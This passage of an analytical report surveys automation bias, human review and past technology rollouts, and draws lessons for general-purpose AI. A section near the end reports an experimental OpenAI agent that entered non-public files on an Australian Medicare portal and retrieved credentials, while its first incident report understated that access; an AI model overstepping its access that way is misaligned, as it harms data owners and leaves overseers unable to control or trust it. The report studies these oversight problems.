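Half the estimates had a ten-second limit. Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more frequent, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without the limit. People with more years of experience relied less on the AI.

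The 7% figure may be too high or too low. People estimating by eye will sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one on a second attempt even without advice, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task alone. But the 560 cases include many in which this error was impossible, because the AI was right or the person was already wrong. The rate would be higher if those cases were excluded.

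*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The group offered flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7.

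Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was perhaps 28 points if the doctors did equally well on the other half. Some of that loss may come from lacking good advice rather than from being misled, since the other group received correct answers. The trial would have needed a third group without AI to separate the two effects.

All the doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial shows that a hospital can't treat such a course as sufficient protection, but it had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not show that the training was useless.

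Doctors may also fail to notice when an AI has misled them. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 experiment in which AI improved accuracy overall, but nearly half of the remaining errors were linked to its misleading advice. The doctors interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them.

Doctors also reject good advice, as many judges do with risk scores. In an American trial with 50 doctors, those who could use GPT-4, an earlier ChatGPT model, scored 76% on complex written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with images because a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the radiologists in Dratsch's study followed wrong suggestions about images too.

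A doctor therefore needs to know when to trust the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 doctors and a newer version of ChatGPT, tested a way to help doctors judge this. All the doctors received advice with serious errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating. The researchers calculated these case ratings from the assessments of three other AI models. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

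The method may work less well in a hospital, because the researchers tested it on errors they had planted, which other models could probably recognise. Models trained on similar medical texts may make the same natural mistakes, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer. A better test would use errors that ChatGPT had made by itself.

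## What the cases share and where they differ

In this table, a fault counts as detected when someone who could act on it recognised it. This was often long after the first person noticed an error.

| Case | Speed of rollout | Who supervised | How visible errors were | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital order entry | Six days in Pittsburgh, one day at each of 17 American hospitals | Doctors, nurses and pharmacists | Staff could see delays, but not the orders lost in Spokane | First report after four days in Spokane, repair after about 11 months |
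| Airline cockpits | Decades for fly-by-wire, a short computer course for the 737 MAX | Two pilots | Pilots knew at once that something was wrong, but not what | Nearly five months from the first MAX crash to the grounding |
| Patriot | In service 19 years before the Iraq war | A small crew | A friendly aircraft looked like a missile | After the aircraft was lost |
| Automated trading | Several days for Knight's new code | Staff who saw positions after the trades | Losses appeared at once, their cause did not | 45 minutes to stop Knight's router |
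| Robodebt | From about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week | Almost nobody | People saw a debt, but not how DHS had calculated it | Lawyers objected before launch; the practice ended three years after full launch |
| Risk scores | Statewide | Judges and child-protection workers | Nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved | Years, through research |
| Driver assistance and robotaxis | Overnight updates for Tesla, city by city for Waymo | Drivers, or remote staff | Obvious to a driver who is watching | Over seven years from Joshua Brown's death to the Autopilot recall |
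| Diagnostic software | Ten years to reach 74% of Medicare mammograms | Radiologists and other doctors | A missed cancer can take years to appear | Nine years from approval to a study with a comparison group |

The cases also differ in who paid for the errors and who gained from the tool:

| Case | Who bore the loss | Who answered for it | Long-run benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital order entry | Patients | No individual; inspectors faulted the software in Spokane | About 6% lower odds of death with electronic records |
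| Airline cockpits | Passengers and crews | Airbus and Air France (both said they would appeal); Boeing paid but escaped conviction | About 70% fewer fatal accidents per flight than the previous generation |
| Patriot | Three allied airmen | Nobody | None of the nine missiles it engaged did any damage |
| Automated trading | Knight's owners and some small investors | Knight, which paid $12 million | Plausible, but these cases don't measure it |
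| Robodebt | Benefit recipients, then taxpayers | The government paid; two officials had acted corruptly but faced no prosecution | None apparent |
| Risk scores | Defendants and victims of crime | Nobody | Small at best |
| Driver assistance and robotaxis | Drivers, passengers and pedestrians | One test driver; Tesla for a third of one crash | Fewer injuries with Waymo, unproven for Tesla |
| Diagnostic software | Patients | Nobody | None from early mammography software, more cancers found with newer AI |

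The speed of a rollout is a poor predictor of harm. The 17 hospitals that switched in a day had no measurable rise in deaths, while the Patriot missile system was nearly two decades old when it shot down two friendly aircraft.

Knight is the only adopter that bore most of the loss itself, and it stopped its router within the hour. Robodebt's losses fell on people who had no say over the scheme, and it continued for years. Harm may well last longer when it falls on people who can't switch the tool off. But Knight's losses also appeared on a screen in dollars, so we can't tell from these two cases whether Knight stopped sooner because the losses were its own or because it could see them.

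### How the risks change with time

Some risks fade as staff learn the tool and procedures settle. Pittsburgh's slow order screens are probably an example, and so are the extra false alarms from early mammography software, which no longer appeared in data from later years. Extra staff and training in the first weeks should help most with these risks.

Other risks grow because the tool usually works. In the 1980s the Army told Patriot crews to avoid the automatic mode, but by 2002 it treated that mode as the default. People also get less practice when a machine does the work, although the evidence that they lose skill is weaker than the evidence that they trust the machine too much. Benefits can also shrink over time, as they did when judges in Kentucky and Virginia gradually returned to their old habits.

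Using a tool for longer does not fix a fault in its design or legal basis. Averaged income was as poor a proof of debt in 2019 as in 2015, and MCAS relied on one sensor on every flight. Continued use exposes more people to the fault until someone changes the design or the rule.

The date of a review therefore matters a good deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design flaw causes 2 errors per 1,000 decisions. Unfamiliarity adds 8 at launch and then half as many each month. Complacency adds nothing at launch, but 0.25 more with every month for two years. After *t* months, the number of errors per 1,000 decisions is

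2 + 8 × (1/2)^*t* + 0.25*t*.

That gives 10 errors at launch, 3.5 after four months and 8 after two years. A manager who reviews the tool at four months sees that errors have fallen by nearly two thirds, and may withdraw the extra staff just before the rate rises. By then, the design flaw already accounts for more than half of the remaining errors.

### Overreliance, missing checks or novelty

Individual overreliance on automation fits the Tempe crash, many of the Autopilot crashes, and the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms. But it does not explain several other cases. Judges often set money bail despite recommendations against it, the crew of the Vincennes acted contrary to correct data, and the 737 MAX pilots fought the automation. Robodebt had almost no reviewers who could have relied on it too much.

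Experiments also suggest that people can rely on automated advice too little as well as too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, the nine-country group followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

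The researchers think military training may have helped the cadets, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice rounds. The public identified 52%, little better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%), so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

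The participants' stake in the task also seems to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their own work, while five of the nine used online workers with little knowledge of the task or interest in the result. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate the bias among professionals. But the radiologists misled by wrong suggestions were also experts doing familiar work.

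More of the disasters happened at organizations that removed checks and spare capacity. Uber removed the second operator and disabled the Volvo's own emergency brakes. DHS sent as many letters in a week as its staff had previously checked in a year. Knight did not have anyone check the technician's work, and nurses in Pittsburgh lost their quick way of getting urgent drugs.

Yet removing a check doesn't always cause harm. In the Swedish trial, AI replaced the second radiologist for most women, and screening found more cancers without missing significantly more. Waymo removed the driver, and its cars injure fewer people. Missing checks also can't explain the disappointing results of risk scores, because judges kept all their powers. The important difference may be whether adopters find out what a check contributes before relying on a system without it. The Swedish researchers measured this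 in a trial, whereas DHS expanded its scheme even though pilot results showed that averaging went wrong.

The novelty of the systems explains the least. It fits Pittsburgh, the early mammography software and perhaps the A320 crash near Strasbourg. But fly-by-wire airliners had carried passengers for 21 years when Air France 447 crashed, and Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years before it ruined the firm. Counting an old system's new situations as novelty too, such as a sky full of friendly aircraft, would make the explanation impossible to disprove, because every unusual event would qualify.

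### The organizational explanation and its limits

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, make a detailed case for the organizational explanation. Their title adapts Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, and AUC is the accuracy measure that Epic reported for its sepsis model. They argue that safety depends on the whole arrangement of people, incentives and equipment, so an accurate component can still contribute to a disaster. From accidents such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, they draw six lessons:

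- Organizations underestimate risk, sometimes because they accept a manufacturer's low estimate of failure.
- Pressure to grow or make a profit overrides caution.
- Constant hurry uses up the safety margin.
- Staff hide bad news, especially if they have no solution to offer.
- Parts that each work as designed can interact to cause an accident.
- Designers push hard decisions onto operators, who then take the blame.

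Silicon Valley Bank and Australian officials both set aside bad news. After the bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates threatened the bank's bonds, it changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. The Australian officials never had the unfavourable legal advice of 2018 finalised.

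Kroll and colleagues accept that individuals make bad decisions, but say these lead to accidents "only when the system's structure allows." They want critics with real authority, records that trace each design decision, and exercises in which a team imagines that the project has failed and works out why. They also warn that managers can't install a safety culture. An official critic whom everyone ignores may only make the organization look careful.

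The most concrete example comes from the engineers who keep large websites running. A team agrees in advance on an error budget, the amount of failure it will tolerate. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up that time, the team delays new features. Managers can usually override the rule, but they have to explain why afterwards. A similar limit on lost orders might have stopped the Department of Veterans Affairs from extending its record system to four more medical centres while users were still having difficulties.

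Kroll and colleagues draw their six lessons only from failures, including the 737 MAX, Air France 447 and the Tempe crash, so they can't show that hurry or commercial pressure is rarer where things go well. The lessons are also broad enough that an investigator could probably find one of them in any large organization. And the lessons don't explain why judges made so little use of risk scores. That had more to do with what judges thought a sentence was for.

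Kroll and colleagues also hold that a system that causes harm is unsafe, however accurate it is. By that standard, paper prescriptions and human drivers are unsafe too. An adopter usually has to choose between two imperfect ways of working, so it needs to know how often each goes wrong.

### What a human reviewer adds

The usual remedy for an imperfect tool is to have a person check its output. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are right, *c* the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right outputs the reviewer spoils. The reviewer makes decisions more accurate only if

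*c*(1 − *p*) > *wp*.

If the tool is right 97% of the time and the reviewer corrects 20% of its errors, review improves accuracy only if *w*, the share of right answers the reviewer changes to wrong ones, is below about 0.6%. The reviewer has to be more discerning when the tool is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers that could be changed by mistake.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

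The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the two together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made its results 0.54 standard deviations worse. In one of the pooled experiments, an AI classified 73% of bird images correctly and people classified 81%, but together they reached 90%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. For spotting fake hotel reviews, an AI was also 73% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 69% with human help because people alone scored only 55%.

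This weakens the case for the usual remedy, human review, since organizations often buy a tool because it outperforms their staff. The best argument for still having a reviewer is that preventing one lethal mistake may be worth losing a percentage point of average accuracy, and few laboratory tasks include lethal mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that results varied widely and that the tasks researchers choose may not represent real workplaces. Dane County's judges, for example, tended to do better than the formula alone would have.

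Making the reviewer work harder has mixed effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, cites an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI when it took extra effort. In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures and attributed them to an AI. Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one let more errors through than the others (a lower *c* in the formula), but they also spoiled fewer correct figures (a lower *w*), and their accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66%).

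People with a poor opinion of AI caught more errors, although fewer than half the participants had answered the questions about attitudes. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions count. Similarly, a Robodebt reviewer might have noticed a duplicated employer but missed that the whole method was unlawful.

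Flawed advice from ChatGPT misled doctors despite their professional pride, so the problem isn't limited to online workers who earn about £2 for the task and have little to lose. Doctors and caseworkers might still take more care than those workers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

Policymakers often require a human reviewer without asking whether one helps. In 2022 the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. Oversight can help. In Allegheny County, workers resisted wrong scores, and in Michigan, findings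 of fraud were wrong about half as often when staff were involved. These examples also support Green's demand for evidence, since we know about the effect in both places only because someone measured it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, proposes four conditions for effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. In Poland, advisers at job centres were formally allowed to change the category an algorithm gave an unemployed person, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In an experiment on hiring and lending decisions, 1,400 professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than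 unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first.

The EDPS recommends several checks on reviewers, including regular audits and a second reviewer who decides without seeing the first answer. Airports test screeners more directly, using software that inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and tells screeners which ones they missed. This measures *c*, which is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows which outputs were wrong. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of *c* is 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points.

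Agreement rates are much less informative than tests with planted errors. EDPS cites an audit that found Spanish police followed a tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence in 95% of cases. That rate would be excellent if the tool was right in those cases and wrong in the rest, but alarming if officers were just approving whatever it recommended. Planted errors have a weakness too, because they resemble mistakes that somebody has already imagined. No test of attention can show whether a reviewer's manager will support an unpopular override.

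A stricter answer is to keep tools out of high-stakes decisions unless they are clearly better than people. People stay alert around a tool that often fails, and a tool that almost never fails does little harm even if nobody checks it. The danger comes from tools that are good enough to win people's trust but still make serious errors. On this view, an organization should hand over only the parts of a task that the tool does nearly perfectly. New Zealand's accident insurer designed its claims software in a similar way in 2018. The program could approve simple claims but had to pass doubtful ones to staff, so it could never refuse anyone.

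"Better" usually means better on average, and a tool can be better on average while doing much worse in unusual cases. It's also hard to show that a tool is better without using it somewhere. The Swedish trial and Waymo's injury figures both depended on large-scale live use. The rule therefore seems too strict as a condition for first use, but reasonable as a condition for removing human checks.

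### Why quiet rollouts are missing from the record

Most of these cases are well documented because something went badly wrong. Governments don't set up royal commissions to investigate agencies whose new software works tolerably well. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that risk reduction is difficult to study because the absence of problems doesn't prove that a system is safe.

Suppose 1,000 organizations adopt a tool and 20 of the rollouts fail badly. Inquiries find that 16 of the 20 had removed a check. How much this tells us depends on the 980 organizations that nobody investigated:

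| Share of quiet rollouts that removed a check | Failure rate with the check removed | Failure rate with the check kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 of 212 (7.5%) | 4 of 788 (0.5%) |
| 80% | 16 of 800 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |

In the first row, removing the check looks very dangerous. In the second, it makes no difference, and the inquiries have found only that removing the check is common. The inquiry reports would be identical in both situations.

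The record also leaves out harm that nobody noticed. Needless detention rarely prompts an inquiry, and doctors can't easily tell that a model like Epic's is performing badly. So the known failures may make adoption look either more or less dangerous than it is.

Studies that chose their sites or cases without knowing the outcome largely avoid this problem. They include the comparison of 17 hospitals, the research on bail and sentencing, and the Swedish screening trial. Most found no overall harm, and some found a benefit. But they cover only a few kinds of tool, and none covers air defence or welfare debts. Regulators could fill some of the gaps by having adopters register a rollout before it starts and publish the results whatever the outcome, as medical researchers do with trials.

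## What the record suggests for more capable AI systems

Most of the tools in the eight cases did one job. MCAS tilted a tailplane, and Robodebt's computers compared two records of income. General-purpose AI systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, can summarise a patient's file, draft a benefits letter and write software. An AI agent can link such tasks on its own. Some of these differences make the eight cases a poor guide to newer systems, others make their warnings more pressing, and at least one favours the newer systems.

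### Uses nobody approved

American regulators approved the first mammography software for marking possible cancers, so researchers could test it for that purpose. A general model is harder to test because nobody has a complete list of what staff do with it. The Swedish screening trial took nearly five years and involved more than 100,000 women to answer one question about one use of AI. A hospital whose staff use a chatbot for fifty tasks can't run a trial that size for each one.

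People also used older tools outside their intended purpose. The Army used Patriot's largely automatic procedures, which suited heavy missile attacks, in skies full of friendly aircraft, and Tesla's customers used Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. An organisation can also restrict a general model to certain uses, for instance by letting it summarise a patient's file but not suggest a dose. General models therefore differ from older tools in degree, and the older cases still apply. Those cases probably understate the problem, because a general model is much easier to put to unintended uses. It seems sensible to test each high-stakes use separately and forbid the untested ones, though staff will then lose some harmless uses.

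### Models that change before anyone has studied them

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Three new AI models came out between September 2025 and February 2026, and the company dropped one of its two main coding tools. The researchers tried to estimate how much each new model had raised output. As a check, they ran the same estimate for August 2025, when no new model came out, and found an equally large "effect". Even with 28 months of detailed records, they could not tell which model had helped.

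If models change every few months, the adoption period may never end. In the previous section's invented example, unfamiliarity adds 8 errors per 1,000 decisions at launch, and this number halves every month. Over two years with one tool, the average is about 0.5 extra errors per 1,000 decisions. If a new model arrives every four months and staff have to learn each one from scratch, the average is about 2.7.

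Staff rarely start again completely, though. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output kept rising as developers gained experience across all three releases, so they probably carried some skill from one model to the next. They may also carry over their trust, and a reviewer who has learned which of the old model's answers to doubt may be wrong about the new one. The early risks therefore seem likely to return in a milder form with each replacement. An adopter can check for this by running the same difficult test cases on every new version before staff use it. This causes some delay, and the adopter has to keep the test cases secret and up to date.

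### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose two doctors each miss a diagnosis in 1% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be wrong in about 1 case in 10,000, so a second opinion is worth having. If both instead follow the same model, and it is wrong in 1% of cases, they will both be wrong in 1 case in 100, and neither will have any reason to suspect a mistake.

Buying from a different vendor gives only limited protection against shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared several hundred models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

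According to a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, described in GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents*, agents belonging to suppliers, customers and strangers will interact, creating risks that no single organisation can fully see or control. Interactions between trading programs created similar risks in 2010.

Shared software also predates more capable AI systems. Horizon ran in thousands of post office branches, and its bugs produced false shortfalls in many of them. Shared software is also quicker to repair. Tesla's Autopilot update, for example, reached nearly 99% of the recalled cars. But somebody first has to notice that scattered errors have a common cause. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis model before anyone tested it independently, and Cerner's customers had been discussing the unknown queue for six years when orders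 in Spokane began disappearing into it.

The older record is probably too reassuring here. Its best studies compare places that had a tool with places that did not. If a vendor changes a model for every customer at once, researchers will have no unaffected places for comparison and could miss a small rise in errors.

### Errors too rare to watch for

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, so as an AI improves and its errors become rarer, a human reviewer is likely to miss a larger share of them.

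A more accurate AI system can be safer even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers miss 16% of its errors, 1.6 errors get through in every 100 cases. If a better tool is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers miss 30% of its errors, only 0.3 get through. Even without a reviewer, the better tool would let through 1 error per 100 cases, fewer than the first tool does with review.

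The gain could disappear if the organisation also makes many more decisions. At 0.3 errors per 100, six times as many cases would produce more uncaught errors than before, and Robodebt increased the number of cases by far more than that. The remaining errors may also be worse, because they occur in unusual cases or look convincing. This difference still favours the newer systems more than critics of automation tend to admit. It weakens the case for having a person watch every output and strengthens the case for planting errors to see which ones reviewers catch.

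### When output doubles and review does not

AI agents can produce work faster than people can read it, and some act before anyone has reviewed their work. Software companies are a good place to study the effects, because they record every change and who checked it.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of code changes each engineer added to the company's products. A colleague customarily reads each change before it is added. The average rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for trends that affected everyone, the researchers attribute an increase of roughly 50% to AI. They are less sure of the exact size because developers chose when to start using the tools.

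The number of people reviewing changes grew by only half, while the company's total number of changes more than tripled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the increase in unreviewed changes, because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes the company made before, it now made about 310. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more than before but still falling behind.

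The share of changes that the company's engineers later had to undo did not rise, and in the days after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain. Human review may have been of little value even before the mandate, since about half of all changes were already approved without comment.

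*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the study calls fleet operators, who apparently run many agents at once. But it was already only about 50% for the same kind of contributor in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI does not explain the whole difference.

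AI code review may not reduce the workload of human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it were no less likely to have trouble keeping up. Some companies have deliberately abandoned human review. The paper quotes the instructions that StrongDM, a software company, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

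On this evidence, human review does not keep pace by itself when an organisation sets a target for output. Software is also an easy case, because engineers can test a change automatically before release and undo it afterwards, whereas a wrong dose or a week without benefits does harm at once. The company's managers could easily have missed the shift, because they tracked the number of finished changes and not how closely anyone had looked at them. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so a more cautious company might see less output and less strain.

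### An agent on an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of its tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model had trouble finding the figure, then gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt.

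The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament. They are in Australian time, but some reports give 18 June because it was still that day in the United States.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opened non-public files on the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident |
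| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff saw the email |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the incident and another 29 to report it. It found the incident during a review of its old records, which it began after its agents were involved in another incident in July at the software company Hugging Face.

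On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he attributed the delay to the company wanting to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned to inform people "even with partial information," and agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he said the company will now notify affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things nobody had intended.

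The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor. But the first account was incomplete. According to the September email, there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys used to get into a system. According to OpenAI's later statement, which IT-Online reproduces, the agent did retrieve some.

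Responsibility was unclear in a way that the older cases only partly anticipate. Nobody at OpenAI told the agent to enter the portal, and nobody at Services Australia had chosen to use it. No individual operator was close enough to the events to become a moral crumple zone. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), so there was an organisation to hold to account, but it was unclear what legal consequences could follow. Laws against computer intrusion usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and here only a piece of software had made the decision to enter. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that it had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a news report.

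Because this was a laboratory accident, its missing safeguards are weak evidence about institutions that adopt finished products. But an agency that buys an agent will have the same difficulty finding out what it did, and may have far less money to spend on the search. OpenAI says it is spending more than US$500,000 a day on its own search. Knight Capital's staff could at least see within minutes that something was wrong. The analogy with judges and radiologists seems to fail most clearly because they decide before anything happens, while an agent can act before anyone reviews its decision. The trading cases are a closer match.

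### The case for optimism

There is some good evidence for expecting a smoother transition this time. More capable systems often make fewer mistakes, as Waymo's injury figures and the Swedish trial suggest. GPT-4 alone also did much better on written medical cases than the doctors who used it. If a tool is much better than the people it assists, an organisation may do more harm by adopting it slowly than by adopting it with poor supervision.

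A language model can also explain its answer, which neither MCAS nor Patriot could do, but the explanation may not help reviewers judge that answer. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Explanations may be more useful to the person affected by the decision, who knows facts the reviewer doesn't. If Robodebt's notices had said "we assumed you earned the same amount every fortnight," many recipients would have seen the error at once. But an explanation helps only if it describes how the system actually reached the result, and a language model can write a plausible account that doesn't.

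AI systems can check one another too. Automated review probably helps explain why the company that He and colleagues studied could skip so much human review without having to undo more changes. Ratings from other models also helped doctors spot errors in ChatGPT's advice, although researchers had planted those errors. Such checks are limited because models tend to share mistakes. A second model is most useful for catching random slips and least useful where both models have the same gap in their training. Before relying on a second model, an organisation can measure the overlap by giving it a few hundred real mistakes made by the first and counting how many it passes.

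The argument for optimism is strong for average performance in familiar conditions, where the older record is also fairly encouraging. It is weaker for unusual cases and shared errors. Even if wrong decisions become rare, the question of who compensates a family that receives one remains open.

### Practices the record supports, and what they cost

A staged rollout with a comparison group has the best evidence behind it. Researchers could distinguish a real change from a coincidence in the Swedish trial and the study of 17 American hospitals, but not in the Pittsburgh study. Stages also let an operator withdraw part of a service, as Waymo did with freeways. The Veterans Affairs rollout shows that stages are of little use if bad results don't delay the next one, so managers should write down in advance what result would make them stop.

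The main drawback is the time it takes to collect enough cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 1% of cases to 1.5%, at the usual level of statistical significance, an organisation needs about 7,700 cases in each group. If serious errors are ten times rarer, it needs about 78,000 in each. A small agency will not have that many cases and would have to pool its results with others. If the tool works, the comparison group also misses its benefits in the meantime. The organisation also needs a vendor willing to keep the old version running for some customers.

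A fallback has to work in practice, not just appear in a manual. Seattle Children's Hospital kept a way of getting urgent drugs outside the new system. The Air France 447 copilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude, and the 737 MAX's manual trim wheel was too stiff to turn when the crew needed it. An organisation can have staff work without the tool for, say, one shift in twenty. In the illustration at the start, people alone make 5% of decisions wrongly and people with the tool 2.4%, so unaided shifts would raise the overall error rate to about 2.5% and lose a twentieth of the time saved. That seems worth accepting to keep the ability to switch the tool off. However, the evidence that such practice preserves the right skills is weak, since Casner's pilots could still fly by hand but had trouble with the thinking that goes with it.

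A named person should be accountable for the tool. Cerner said that a Veterans Affairs leader had approved the queue that lost 11,000 orders, but the leader denied knowing about it. Two Australian departments shared responsibility for Robodebt, and each could treat its legality as partly the other's concern. Australian government guidance on cyber security, *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), recommends that organisations appoint a named executive who is accountable for the risks from both attackers' use of AI and the organisation's own. The owner needs a budget and the power to withdraw the tool. An owner with neither is a moral crumple zone, who takes the blame for failures they could not prevent. An owner may also hold back a tool that would have helped, because they will be blamed for its failures but not for withholding it.

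People who receive a decision need a way to appeal to somebody who can change it. Robodebt's recipients could appeal, but one person's successful appeal changed nothing for the others. Appeals protect other people only if the organisation has to count the successful ones and look for a common cause. The organisation should also stop collecting a disputed debt until the appeal is decided.

Appeals are expensive. If an agency sends 20,000 notices a week, one recipient in ten appeals, and each appeal takes two hours, the appeals require 4,000 hours of work a week, or more than 100 full-time staff. An agency that cannot pay for those staff probably cannot afford to send that many notices.

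Finally, somebody on duty must have the authority to stop the system and must have practised doing it. Knight's staff had no clear instructions on when to disconnect the router. Waymo kept accepting passengers for almost an hour after its cars' requests for help began to accumulate. Exchanges can rely on automatic trading halts, but these are hard to copy where no single number shows that something is wrong. A manager can run a simple drill by announcing a fault without warning and timing how long the system keeps issuing decisions.

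Stopping a system has drawbacks even when it's the right decision. After its agents' activities came to light, OpenAI paused training and evaluation involving tool use for its most capable models. The Australian guidance asks boards to accept brief outages of internet-facing services so that staff can fix weaknesses quickly. In a hospital, switching off order entry for an hour could hurt patients, so the authority to stop a system is of little use without a fallback.

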